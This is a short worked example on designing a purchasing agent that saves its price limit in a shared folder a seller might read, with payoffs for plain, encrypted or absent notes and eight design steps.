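Suppose an agent buys a machine part for a company. On Monday it works out the most it should pay and saves the figure in a note in a shared folder. On Tuesday it reads the note and bargains with a seller, who may have looked in the folder. If the note is unencrypted, the company gains an average of $30 when the seller hasn't read it and $5 when the seller has. If the note is encrypted, the average gain is $26 whether or not the seller looks, because encryption costs $4. Without a note, the agent forgets its limit and the average gain is $20.

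The designer can work through these steps in order:

1. List everything that leaves the agent apart from its official actions. Here that includes the text of the note, the time the agent saved it, and the agent's running time and heat.
2. Give every test copy its own folder. Otherwise a copy that shows what the agent would do might overwrite the note that the real agent is about to read.
3. Find out which items affect the payoff. Let the agent bargain from a private copy of its note, put a different figure in the shared folder, and see whether the seller's price changes. Do the same for the time of saving. Anything that makes no difference can stay internal.
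4. Write the remaining items into the payout rule. If the seller responds to the text, saving a note is an action and reading one is an observation. If the seller can also edit the note, the rule should say how often that happens.
5. Make sure the agent can choose what it writes. Here it needs the options of encrypting the note and of writing nothing, which software that always saves plain text would deny it.
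6. Separate the thinking whose side effects the agent will ignore. It might simulate hundreds of negotiations to find its limit. If it does this on a machine with no access to the shared folder, the seller can't read the drafts, and ignoring that risk is reasonable.
7. Check whether the seller resembles the agent. A seller that uses the same model might work out the limit without seeing the note, and encryption would then cost $4 and hide nothing. This is the case in which a self-predicting agent has the most to offer.
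8. Decide how to treat a reader whose habits are unknown. If the seller reads the folder with probability r, a plain note averages 30 − 25r dollars, which beats encryption only when r is below 0.16. With good records of who opens the folder, the designer can estimate r and let the agent maximise its average. Without them, the worst cases are $5 for a plain note, $20 for no note and $26 for an encrypted one, so the agent should encrypt, at a cost of $4 whenever the seller wasn't going to look.
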